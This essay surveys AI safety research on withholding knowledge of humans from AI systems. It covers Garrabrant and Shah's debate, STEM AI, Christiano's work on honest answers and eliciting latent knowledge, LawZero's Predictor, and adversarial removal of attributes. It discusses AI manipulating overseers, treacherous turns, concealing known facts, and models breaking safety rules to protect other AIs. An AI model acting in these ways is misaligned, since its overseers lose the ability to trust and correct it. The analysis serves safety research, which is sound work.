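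Even without a human model, the audit is not completely independent. If the reviewers reject a design, the makers will change the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. In the invented example, a system that could produce only bad designs would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one past the reviewers in ten independent attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but they expect this selection pressure to be weaker than when the system itself searches for designs that reviewers will approve, because the system searches far more often than its makers debug it.

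One reader pointed out that transit is a favourable example because travel times and reliability can show whether a network is good without anyone's opinion. No such measurements exist for most of what people value, so it is less clear what goal a system without a human model would have in those cases.

### When the system does not work as designed

The second argument assumes that developers have a sound theory of safe AI but make mistakes when they implement it. Since they may accidentally build a system slightly different from the one they intended, every such system must be safe too. Mistakes change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge. If the system knows what people want and fear, its behaviour may come to depend on that too, and Kumar and Garrabrant think such mistakes are more dangerous than others.

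One argument for building systems that do not model humans is that they might do less harm if a bug turned a system for one limited task into one that maximises some quantity without limit. It would be better for that quantity to be something abstract, such as the number of puzzles solved, than something about human preferences. As a toy example, a sign error could make a system minimise human satisfaction instead of maximising it. That system would have an incentive to keep people alive and suffering, whereas one that maximises the number of puzzles solved might kill them by taking the resources they need.

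OpenAI had a minor accident of this kind when it trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural, so the model kept writing natural language while optimizing for negative sentiment. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Because the reward contained information about what people found offensive, reversing its sign trained the model to produce offensive text.

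Manipulation is another risk. A good psychological model would help a system predict which loopholes its operators will overlook, hide what it is doing, or talk them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader called this magical thinking and gave the example of a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would stop the project on the grounds that the model was too similar to one that plans the perfect crime. The example shows that "close" needs a definition, which Garrabrant supplied two years later.

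Threats are the third risk listed under bugs. If an AI accurately represents human values and tries to satisfy them, other actors could extract concessions from it by preparing to harm people. Another reader agreed that the danger was serious but did not think it had much to do with bugs, since anyone with goals can be threatened. This seems right, because the argument counts against giving an AI human values at all, even if the code is perfect.

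Two further concerns depend on how closely a model resembles the people it represents. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulations "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

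### What they concede

The post gives four reasons why such systems would be difficult to build or use. The most basic is that they may not be very useful. Giving people access to an AI that can prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, but knows nothing about what they value, would not obviously lead to a future they want. Somebody must first turn human problems into well-specified tasks that don't mention humans, either alone or with the help of systems that also lack human models.

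Those tasks would still contain traces of people. A transit system has passengers, so even a description of the problem reveals something about them. A set of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote it, especially if the author chose puzzles that resemble human problems.

The third difficulty is specification. Designers who write down an objective usually leave out something they care about, so many want the machine to infer what they mean. It is hard to see how it could do that without modelling them. Finally, systems that model humans may perform better. Some human ways of thinking may be worth copying, and these may carry a lot of information about human preferences that a developer cannot easily separate out.

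One reader connected these difficulties by counting bits. Each bit of information about what the designers want halves the set of behaviours the system might adopt, so picking out one behaviour in a million takes about 20 bits. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few of them, and the rest have to come from knowledge of what people want. On this view, the most useful systems must be the ones that know most about us. The argument is strongest for open-ended tasks. A program that plays Go, by contrast, needs only the rules and a definition of winning, which contain little information about the people who play it.

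### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a recorded conversation on 28 February 2021. By then his main reason for avoiding human models was that overseers who look inside a system would find it hard to tell modelling people from manipulating them. The post had not given this reason, which had replaced, as his main concern, the risk that a system which models people might slip into manipulating them. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish superhuman thinking about physics from thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers honestly from one that is trying to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thinking about humans than to permit only the honest kind.

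This gives "close" a usable meaning and also deals with the police example, since anyone can inspect a simple statistical model. But the case then depends on how good oversight will become. Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that it would be good enough.

Shah also thought Garrabrant was blaming the wrong part of the design. In his view, how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task, and the source of the feedback in training matters less. His example was Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of an AI, a new model learns to imitate the two together, and the process repeats with the new model as the helper. Developers could use this method to build an AI that is very good at physics and knows little about people.

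Garrabrant replied that the method requires people to do more than physics, because they also have to oversee how the AI reaches its answers. Shah agreed and generalized the point. Feedback on results can be almost independent of humans, since a prediction in physics is either right or wrong. Feedback on the process depends on what a person considers good reasoning, and if there is no simple, human-independent account of that, the system will learn a lot about people. Shah said process feedback might multiply the information about humans by ten in physics, though he admitted he had made up that number. In sales or marketing it might add 1 per cent, because those tasks already involve so much information about people. He said afterwards that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim.

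Developers could drop the process feedback, but neither man was enthusiastic about Christiano's method without it. The system would then have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and its makers might be unable to follow its reasoning. Garrabrant thought that overseers may be unable to detect manipulation if humans guide the system, but may be unable to understand its reasoning at all if they don't. He was not sure which risk was worse, and argued that this was a reason to investigate both.

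Shah thought the system without human models was safer as long as it was only somewhat smarter than people. A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators, requires a good model of those operators. But if developers kept making the system more capable, he was far more afraid of this approach than of Christiano's. A system with goals would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant answered that he did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

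They differed most over whether the plan could work. Garrabrant's case depended on three claims: that an AI could do advanced science without human models, that this would be safer, and that science alone would be enough to save the world. He thought the chance that all three were true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each. He agreed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shows that some scientific problems can be solved without human models. But he would have bet against anyone managing to train an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from people is much easier.

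To illustrate how science might be enough, Garrabrant described what he called a silly plan. The AI would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains, and people would then run an enormous tree of simulated humans who consult one another. He meant it to show that technology could open up a safer route to an AI that does know about people. An audience member objected that the problem of making AI safe would remain even if new technology gave somebody control of the world. Garrabrant and Shah both thought the plan was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant favoured work on it because he thought the alternatives were doomed too, whereas Shah considered the approach based on Christiano's method more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah did support steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

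Another audience member asked about AIs that think about agents in general but know nothing specific about humans. Such an AI might attack whoever was running it without knowing what kind of creature that was. Both men would have excluded this subject too, but Garrabrant worried that doing so might be impossible, because very capable systems might have to think about agents to achieve anything powerful.

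### STEM AI and its weaknesses

In May 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described the most concrete version of the plan, called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a model is computing, to check that it isn't modeling anything outside its sandbox.

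*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an earlier, related idea: an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved in advance. According to the entry, such an AI would need, among other things, a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans only partly affect. In one version, people approve each new subject by hand, which would be hard to keep up if the AI came across a new subject involving humans every second.

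Hubinger expects that a STEM AI trained to perfection would probably have goals that conflict with human interests, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. The plan therefore relies on the sandbox to stop those goals from developing. But a model that thinks only about things in its sandbox could still create other models that think about what lies outside. Hobson's secret-keeping AI has the same weakness, since it could build an unrestricted successor. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective or making sure that any such search ignores long-term consequences. He hopes that both would be easier without human models, since modelling an agent may make a system more like one.

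A system restricted to STEM would also have fewer uses than a general one. Hubinger thinks this may be acceptable, because cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than anything a general AI would provide. He sees a bigger problem in that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help researchers align later AIs, because alignment work requires thinking about humans and what they want. STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be safe. Developers might reduce the danger by focusing on projects such as whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a complete human brain, but Hubinger doubts whether this would be possible or would help. Garrabrant's Jupiter plan depends on much the same technology.

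### Systems trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of general-purpose AI have since mostly trained on human data. Much of the text that language models learn to predict is about what people think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that such training could make an AI learn to hide its plans sooner, because the text includes people modelling one another. He thought that predicting human Go games in detail might have a similar effect, whereas an AI that learns to win by playing against itself doesn't need to guess what a human player was thinking.

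To apply STEM AI to a model of this kind, its developers would have to remove the models of humans it already contains or start again with different data. Restricting the data to scientific papers would help only partly, because people write those too, for human readers. Shah's prediction that it is easier to learn reasoning from people has held up well so far, but as a result the most capable general systems have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

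*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives during training on text could explain some of the misbehaviour now seen in AI models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs when this does nothing for the user. If so, the concern about unexpected agents deserves more weight than Kumar and Garrabrant gave it. But other parts of training could also produce this behaviour.

That paper also proposes a different remedy from theirs, building on Scientist AI, a plan set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that keeps knowledge of humans but tries to remove goals. The system only estimates how probable things are given the evidence, and its training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions after deployment. Its data record who said what and in what context, so that a person's claim or wish counts as an observation about that person and not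 as a fact or a goal to adopt. Such a system could know exactly which flaws the transit reviewers overlook. Its safety would depend on having no incentive to use this knowledge, a condition that Garrabrant thought overseers could not check.

At least one company plans to build a system without human data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British investment fund, announced in April 2026 that it was backing Ineffable Intelligence, a laboratory led by David Silver, the former head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by another investor, that the planned system will learn entirely from the consequences of its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The company has not yet achieved this, and the investors present it as a way to surpass human knowledge, not as a safety measure. They also hope that the system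 will rediscover language. The system would be an agent from the outset and would have learned to reason without any human guidance. Garrabrant was prepared to consider that risk in exchange for a system that knew nothing about people.

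## The case for methods that stay safe when the AI knows us

In a June 2021 post, Paul Christiano also considered hiding facts about people from an AI, but decided against relying on it. He wanted an AI to answer questions honestly, and he feared that training would teach it to say what a person would say instead. Knowing little about people would make it harder for the AI to do this. But he expected it to learn about them anyway, so he preferred to look for training methods that would work even on an AI with a good model of humans.

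### Is there a cat in the room?

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the simplest way to train such an AI. Developers train one model to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it will also answer questions that people can't. If the model buys a share because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. If it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks.

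A model could do well in this training by answering honestly from what it knows (the intended policy) or by giving whatever answer scores well, for example by predicting what a person would say (the instrumental policy).

Suppose a model is shown camera footage and asked, "Is there a cat in the room?" The camera works throughout training, and people supply the answers by watching the footage. Later, a hacker makes the camera show a video of a cat. The model can detect from other evidence, such as the camera's network traffic, that the footage is fake, but a person watching it cannot.

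| | Footage | Room | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cat | Cat | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No cat | No cat | No | No |
| After the hack | Cat | No cat | No | Yes |

The two policies get the same score in training, so the score can't tell developers which one they have. Developers find out only when people are wrong, which is when they most need an honest answer. Christiano's more serious example is a model that correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice but conceals this when answering questions.

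One reader doubted that an honest answer clearly differs from the answer a human would give. If someone asks about a security breach, "no one entered the data centre" may be a fair answer even though authorised staff went in. Christiano agreed that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But if an intruder entered and altered the surveillance logs, "no one entered" is plainly wrong, and a model that imitates people who trust the logs will give that answer.

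### Reusing a human model

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives Christiano's first argument that training might favour the instrumental policy. A model that predicts events in a world full of people must already be able to predict people. The instrumental policy only requires the model to look up its prediction of the answer a person would put into the training set. The intended policy requires rules for translating the model's internal description of the world into ordinary language, and these may take much more information to specify.

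Christiano's illustrative figures are a trillion bits for the world-model, which he calls N, plus 10,000 for the honest translation or 1,000 for looking up the human answer. Under a simplicity prior, a model that takes n bits to specify has a probability proportional to 2^−n. The odds in favour of the instrumental model are then

2^−(N + 1,000) / 2^−(N + 10,000) = 2^9,000

to one. Training examples on which both models give the same answer leave these odds unchanged.

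Mistakes in the training answers further favour the instrumental model if it can predict them. Suppose it gives a labeller's wrong answer a probability of 99 per cent, while the intended model gives it 1 per cent. Each such mistake shifts the odds towards the instrumental model by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. Even if the developers could give the intended model an initial advantage of 9,000 bits, about 1,360 mistakes would cancel it.

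The remedy that Christiano proposed hides nothing. The model learns both ways of answering, as two "heads" attached to the same world-model. Training first settles both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of reliable answers. Almost every possible description of people fails this condition, because most imaginable people would not use language correctly. If only a fraction 2^−10,000 of the descriptions pass, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

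(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the cost of the instrumental model, because the honest head has paid for itself by helping to describe people.

To break the tie, the developers add cases where ordinary labellers make mistakes but a more careful process, with more recordings and help from AI, catches them. They also train only on comparisons where they are confident one answer is better. Christiano called the assumptions behind the tie-break "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a researcher who had worked on the idea with him, identified many problems and ways to patch some of them.

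### Translating through observations

His second argument, in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, applies even if the AI has no other reason to predict people. An AI may describe the world in terms people don't use. For example, it might classify plants without a category for trees. To say how many trees are in a garden, it would then need a map c from a state s′ in its own world-model to a state s in the human one.

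That map may be complicated, and there is a short cut. The AI can work out what the camera would show, and then what a person would conclude from the footage:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Here O′(s′) is the footage state s′ produces according to the AI's world-model, O(s) is the footage state s produces according to the human's, and P gives the person's beliefs after watching. In the cat example, c translates a real cat as a real cat and a hacked camera as a hacked camera. The shortcut c* translates both as a real cat because they produce the same footage.

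The short cut requires a description of the human world-model but not of the map c. Christiano thought the short cut could well be the simpler of the two, and that his two-headed method would not remove its advantage, but he was not very confident of this. He also did not believe that people think the way the argument assumes, although he expected a similar difficulty in more realistic cases.

Continuity might distinguish c from c*. If a small change to the hacker's fake video adds an obvious glitch, a viewer will notice the hack, so the output of c* jumps from "cat" to "hacked camera". The intended map, c, gives "hacked camera" with or without the glitch. Christiano found this idea appealing but couldn't turn it into a training method, because it is very hard to learn what such a change corresponds to inside the AI's world-model.

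*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) replaced these posts with a fuller statement of the problem, which is how to get a model to report facts it already knows, such as that someone has tampered with the cameras. The problem is now usually called ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls the two policies the direct translator and the human simulator. It suggests rewarding a model whose answers vary more, because the human simulator always gives the same answers about identical footage. A model could presumably also earn this reward by drawing distinctions unrelated to the truth.

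### What hiding facts would achieve

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano asks whether developers could block these routes by withholding facts about people or details of the training process. An AI with no information about humans would have no human model to reuse, so it would have to learn from scratch how people answer questions. That could make the instrumental policy harder to learn than the intended one.

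Let K be the number of bits the AI still lacks about how people answer questions. On his earlier figures, the instrumental policy then takes 1,000 + K bits beyond the world-model and the intended policy takes 10,000, so hiding information works only if K is above 9,000. Suppose a full description of how people answer takes 50,000 bits and the developers withhold all of it. If the AI can infer 42,000 of those bits from other things, K is 8,000, and the instrumental policy again needs fewer bits than the intended one.

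Christiano thought some inference of this kind was inevitable, because human artefacts contain information about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The layout of a supermarket, for instance, shows which foods people think of as similar. He pointed out that the intended policy might be unable to use such knowledge, so the leak could help only the competing policy. Training might then produce something between the two. He wrote that a moderate leak might be harmless, but that it would make him quite uncomfortable.

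Hiding facts doesn't prevent translation through observations. To use this short cut, the AI must know what people conclude from what they see, and the training answers contain that information. Each training example consists of footage, a question, and the answer a person gave after seeing what happened. With enough examples, the AI can infer the human world-model. The developers can't withhold the answers, because the AI needs them to learn to answer questions in human terms.

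### Hiding a method and hiding a key

More generally, Christiano objected to "security through obscurity", which means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a system works. Cryptographers try to avoid this by assuming that an attacker knows the whole encryption method and keeping only the key secret. A good key is random, so nothing else the attacker knows helps to guess it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, which lets the defender keep up with faster computers. The owner can also replace a stolen key.

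Facts about human psychology have none of these advantages. They are connected to many other facts, nobody can make them longer as AI improves, and people can't replace their psychology after a leak. Hobson's randomly generated secret is much more like a key. Christiano worried about any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He had the same concern about Kumar and Garrabrant's approach, but thought it was particularly serious for question answering.

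The comparison applies even to an AI that isn't trying to find anything out. Training favours whatever predicts the answers, so a more capable model may acquire facts about people because they are useful. The objection is to a design that becomes dangerous as soon as the facts get out. It does not rule out hiding facts as an extra precaution, or for a limited time, as Garrabrant had in mind.

Christiano hoped to make the training process too complex for the instrumental policy to predict by having other AI systems take part in it. A model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself, so developers could use stronger helpers as the model grew. He compared this to hiding a key, or to assuming that the defender has more computing power, rather than to hiding the details of a protocol.

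He also conceded that hiding information about humans breaks the hardness arguments in both of his earlier posts. The reuse argument clearly breaks, because the instrumental policy takes little extra work only when the AI already has a human model. It is less clear why the argument about translation through observations would break, since he had just said that hiding information could not prevent such translation. He may have meant that his comparison of how much work each policy takes no longer holds when the facts are hidden, even though the danger remains.

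Christiano could imagine returning to these arguments if other approaches turned out to be dead ends, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet". A reader recommended Hobson's secret-keeping AI as a place to start, and a reply raised the problem of testing for ignorance with an adversary that already knows the facts.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, is trying to get honest answers from AI without hiding facts about people from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, makes a safety argument for the Predictor, the part of the Scientist AI plan that estimates probabilities. The interviewer Wiblin summarises the plan as asking what is probably true instead of what a human would say next.

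The Predictor takes two statements, x and y, and returns the probability that y is true given x. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and all the training data. Some of the data are factual observations, which record a measurement, a proof or the output of a program. Scientist AI treats everything else as a communication act, a record that a certain source said something.

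A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might explain the data. Whenever somebody asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true as one of these facts, so the Predictor has to estimate both the probability that the claim is true and the probability that somebody would make it. Users can then ask for either probability.

In the cat example, suppose that there is a cat in the room one time in five, and that the network traffic makes it 90 per cent likely that a hacker is playing a video of a cat. The camera shows a cat. If it is working, there must be a cat, and if it is hacked, the footage is no evidence either way. The probability of a cat is

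0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

A viewer who doesn't know about the hack will almost certainly say that there is a cat. An ideal Predictor would give about 22 per cent for "there is a cat in the room" and nearly 100 per cent for "the viewer will say that there is a cat". It needs a good model of humans to estimate what the viewer will say, but it does not use that estimate as its answer to whether there is a cat.

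This deals with one of Christiano's two reasons for expecting the instrumental policy. A viewer's mistake is no longer a wrong label, because it is true that the viewer said it. The other reason, simplicity, is harder to deal with. Most data outside mathematics and formal science are communication acts, so the Predictor might learn to treat "there is a cat in the room" as meaning "people would say there is a cat in the room".

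Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the literal meaning because a single fact about the world can explain many statements, measurements and contradictions at once, whereas a divergent meaning would need extra bits to explain the same evidence. Christiano's argument points the other way, since a model that already predicts people needs almost nothing more to give the human answer. Bengio and colleagues treat the literal reading as an assumption to test, for example by comparing a Predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody said.

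### What LawZero claims to prove

An accurate forecaster can still influence events. In one example from the paper, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Within certain limits, every forecast makes itself accurate. If the Predictor gives a 70 per cent chance of a rise, that becomes the actual chance. The Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting likely rises below 10 and likely falls above it, and all of its forecasts would be accurate.

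This is why Scientist AI's training does not reward a Predictor for the consequences of its predictions. The developers can record outcomes only as data for a later training run. In the formal version, training must treat futures the same way if the prior does not distinguish between them. In the example, a Predictor with this symmetry would have to pull towards −10 as strongly as towards 10, so it could not steer the number to 10 from every side. It could still steer the number towards 0, because that goal is symmetrical, and the authors acknowledge this gap.

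Their main theorem concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to block risky outputs. A Predictor is dangerous if its guarded use would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If we group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. With hypothetical figures of one in a billion for R_shell and a thousand for C_bad, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

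The authors call the bound algebraic, so the argument depends on both factors being small. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risk consistently across many queries, which random errors would almost never do. But the instrumental policy could produce that pattern with one simple rule, which is to report what people would say. A Predictor that followed this rule might underestimate the harm whenever people would be fooled. The size of C_bad therefore depends on Christiano's original question of whether training favours that rule. The authors argue that C_bad is probably small because training never rewards the consequences of predictions. That removes one reason training might favour dangerous Predictors, but Christiano's simplicity argument did not depend on such rewards.

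LawZero announced the paper under the title *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which claims more than the theorem supports. The safety case also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the Predictor towards harm, and that guarded use of the ideal posterior would be safe. It does not cover malicious prompts, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The authors also say that they have only partly solved ELK. The Explainer must state its reasons in words that people can inspect, but the network could hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

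## Can training against an adversary remove a fact from a model?

Developers can try to remove information from a model by training it against an adversary. This suits secrets that vary from case to case, such as the gender of a text's author. A fixed fact, such as the human genome, is the same in every example, so an adversary could learn to give the right answer without looking at the model.

### The adversarial game

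Suppose a company wants a program to sort messages into happy and sad without regard to the writer's gender. The program has an encoder h, which turns a message x into a list of numbers h(x) called its representation, and a classifier c, which predicts the mood y from the representation. An adversary a receives the same representation and predicts the secret s, the writer's gender. The training data must include the mood and the writer's gender for every message.

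A loss L measures how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If half of the writers are women, an adversary with no information about a writer's gender does best by predicting 50 per cent for each message, which gives a loss of 1 bit per message. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.152 bits.

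In each round, the encoder processes a batch of messages, the classifier and the adversary make their predictions, and the training program works out both losses. It then adjusts the classifier to lower the classifier's loss, and the adversary to lower the adversary's loss. It adjusts the encoder to lower the classifier's loss but raise the adversary's, so the encoder minimises

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), s)

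where λ sets how much hiding the secret matters compared with predicting the mood.

Developers usually run all this as one minimisation by putting a gradient reversal layer, g_λ, between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged. But when the training program works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, the layer multiplies the signal that reaches the encoder by −λ. The combined objective is

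min over h, c and a of L(c(h(x)), y) + L(a(g_λ(h(x))), s)

Despite the plus sign, the reversal makes the encoder raise the adversary's loss.

### What a failed adversary proves

Write R for the representation and S for the secret. Any adversary's average loss equals H(S|R) plus a penalty, never negative, for the gap between its probabilities and the correct ones. Therefore

H(S) − (the adversary's average loss) ≤ I(S;R)

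If the secret has an entropy of 1 bit and an adversary reaches a loss of 0.4 bits, the representation must contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the secret. If the adversary's loss is 1 bit, this lower bound is zero, which holds for any representation. Training the encoder against the adversary pushes the bound down but may hardly change the mutual information itself.

The encoder can raise the adversary's loss without removing any information. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the adversary has learned to read it. If the encoder swaps the two codes, the adversary gets everyone wrong, even though the representation still fully encodes sex. The adversary then adapts, and the encoder can swap the codes again. An adversary that keeps adapting too late may be right only about half the time, but anyone who studies the finished encoder will find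 a fixed code.

The obvious check is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new adversary from scratch. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) did this with tweets. The networks predicted either a tweet's mood, judged by emojis that the researchers then deleted, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The secrets were the writer's race, gender and age, each reduced to two groups of equal size. The race labels came from a statistical estimate based on location and vocabulary, so they really distinguished African-American English from Standard American English. The gender and age labels covered 436 users whose LinkedIn profiles annotators had consulted.

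When the task was mood and the secret was race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it reached 56.0 per cent. The other combinations gave similar results, again with the adversary at around 50 per cent:

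| Task | Secret | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. For gender, it reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing by only about a sixth.

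An accuracy of 56 per cent implies a leak of at least 0.010 bits per tweet. Even a leak this small adds up when an attacker has many messages by the same person. If the attacker's errors on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

Stronger adversaries helped in some cases. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries cut the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8 per cent in the mood task, but tripling λ increased the attacker's advantage over guessing from 6.0 to 10.2 points. The network failed to learn to predict mood with λ at 5, and failed to learn its main task with ten adversaries. Attackers also beat chance on the encoder's own training data, with accuracies between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent, so the leak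 was not just a failure to generalise to new data. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that developers should verify it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attacker for the mention task did poorly on new samples and on other kinds of text, which suggests that it relied on correlations peculiar to one sample. That weakens the claim that the network had learned anything general about race or gender. The adversary's score is still unreliable evidence of removal, because the adversary had trained on that same sample and missed those correlations. In the mood task, Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had also reached 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen.

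### Information that a given predictor can use

An attacker's success depends partly on what kind of predictor it is, so anyone claiming that a secret is gone should state which predictors the claim covers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to do this. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

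Let V be the class of predictors that somebody is able to use, including those that ignore the representation and always give the same answer. The uncertainty that remains for such a person is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in V can achieve:

H_V(S|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(S|R)]

Write H_V(S) for the lowest loss without the representation. The usable information is then

I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R)

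If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains fewer predictors but still includes every fixed answer, usable information is equal or lower. A representation guards the secret against V if no predictor in V does better with the representation than without it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, allow a small tolerance ε and require I_V(R → S) < ε.

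Computation on R cannot increase its ordinary mutual information with S, but it can increase the usable information. For example, decrypting the messages makes them useful to people who could not have decrypted them themselves. Each layer of a neural network is also a computation, so a secret that simple predictors cannot recover at one layer may be easy for them to recover at the next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information about a variable even when little of that information is usable.

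Simple classes are easier to test. When a developer estimates I_V from n examples, Xu and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms, one of which grows with the flexibility of V. The other is

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

where B limits the size of the predictors' log-probabilities and the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. Suppose the predictors never give any answer a probability below 1 per cent, and the developer wants 98 per cent confidence. With 10,000 examples, this term alone is 0.40 bits, and a million examples reduce it to 0.04. These are worst cases and the actual error will usually be smaller. Still, the bound cannot certify from a test on 10,000 messages that a one-bit secret has gone.

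### Equal averages

For linear predictors, developers can do without the adversarial game. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation guards a secret against all such predictors exactly when every group has the same average representation:

E[R | S = s] = E[R] for every value s

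The proof that equal averages are enough uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, they get the same average prediction, and always giving that prediction would do at least as well as the linear predictor.

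Conversely, suppose the averages differ by a vector d, and let p be the proportion of women. If we start with the best constant predictor and give the representation a tiny weight in the direction of d, women's scores rise relative to men's, and the loss begins to fall at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)|d|². A linear predictor can therefore beat the constant one.

The erasure method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with a formula:

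r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here x is a representation. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that are correlated with the secret, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the representations least in mean squared distance. For a secret with two values, it removes one dimension out of 768 in BERT, an early language model. Because a later layer might make the secret readable again, *LEACE* also describes applying the formula to each layer in turn.

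Equal averages can still leave the whole secret in place. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and messages come in four equally common kinds:

| r₁ | r₂ | Writer | r₁ + r₂ | r₁ × r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Woman | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Woman | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Man | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Man | 0 | −1 |

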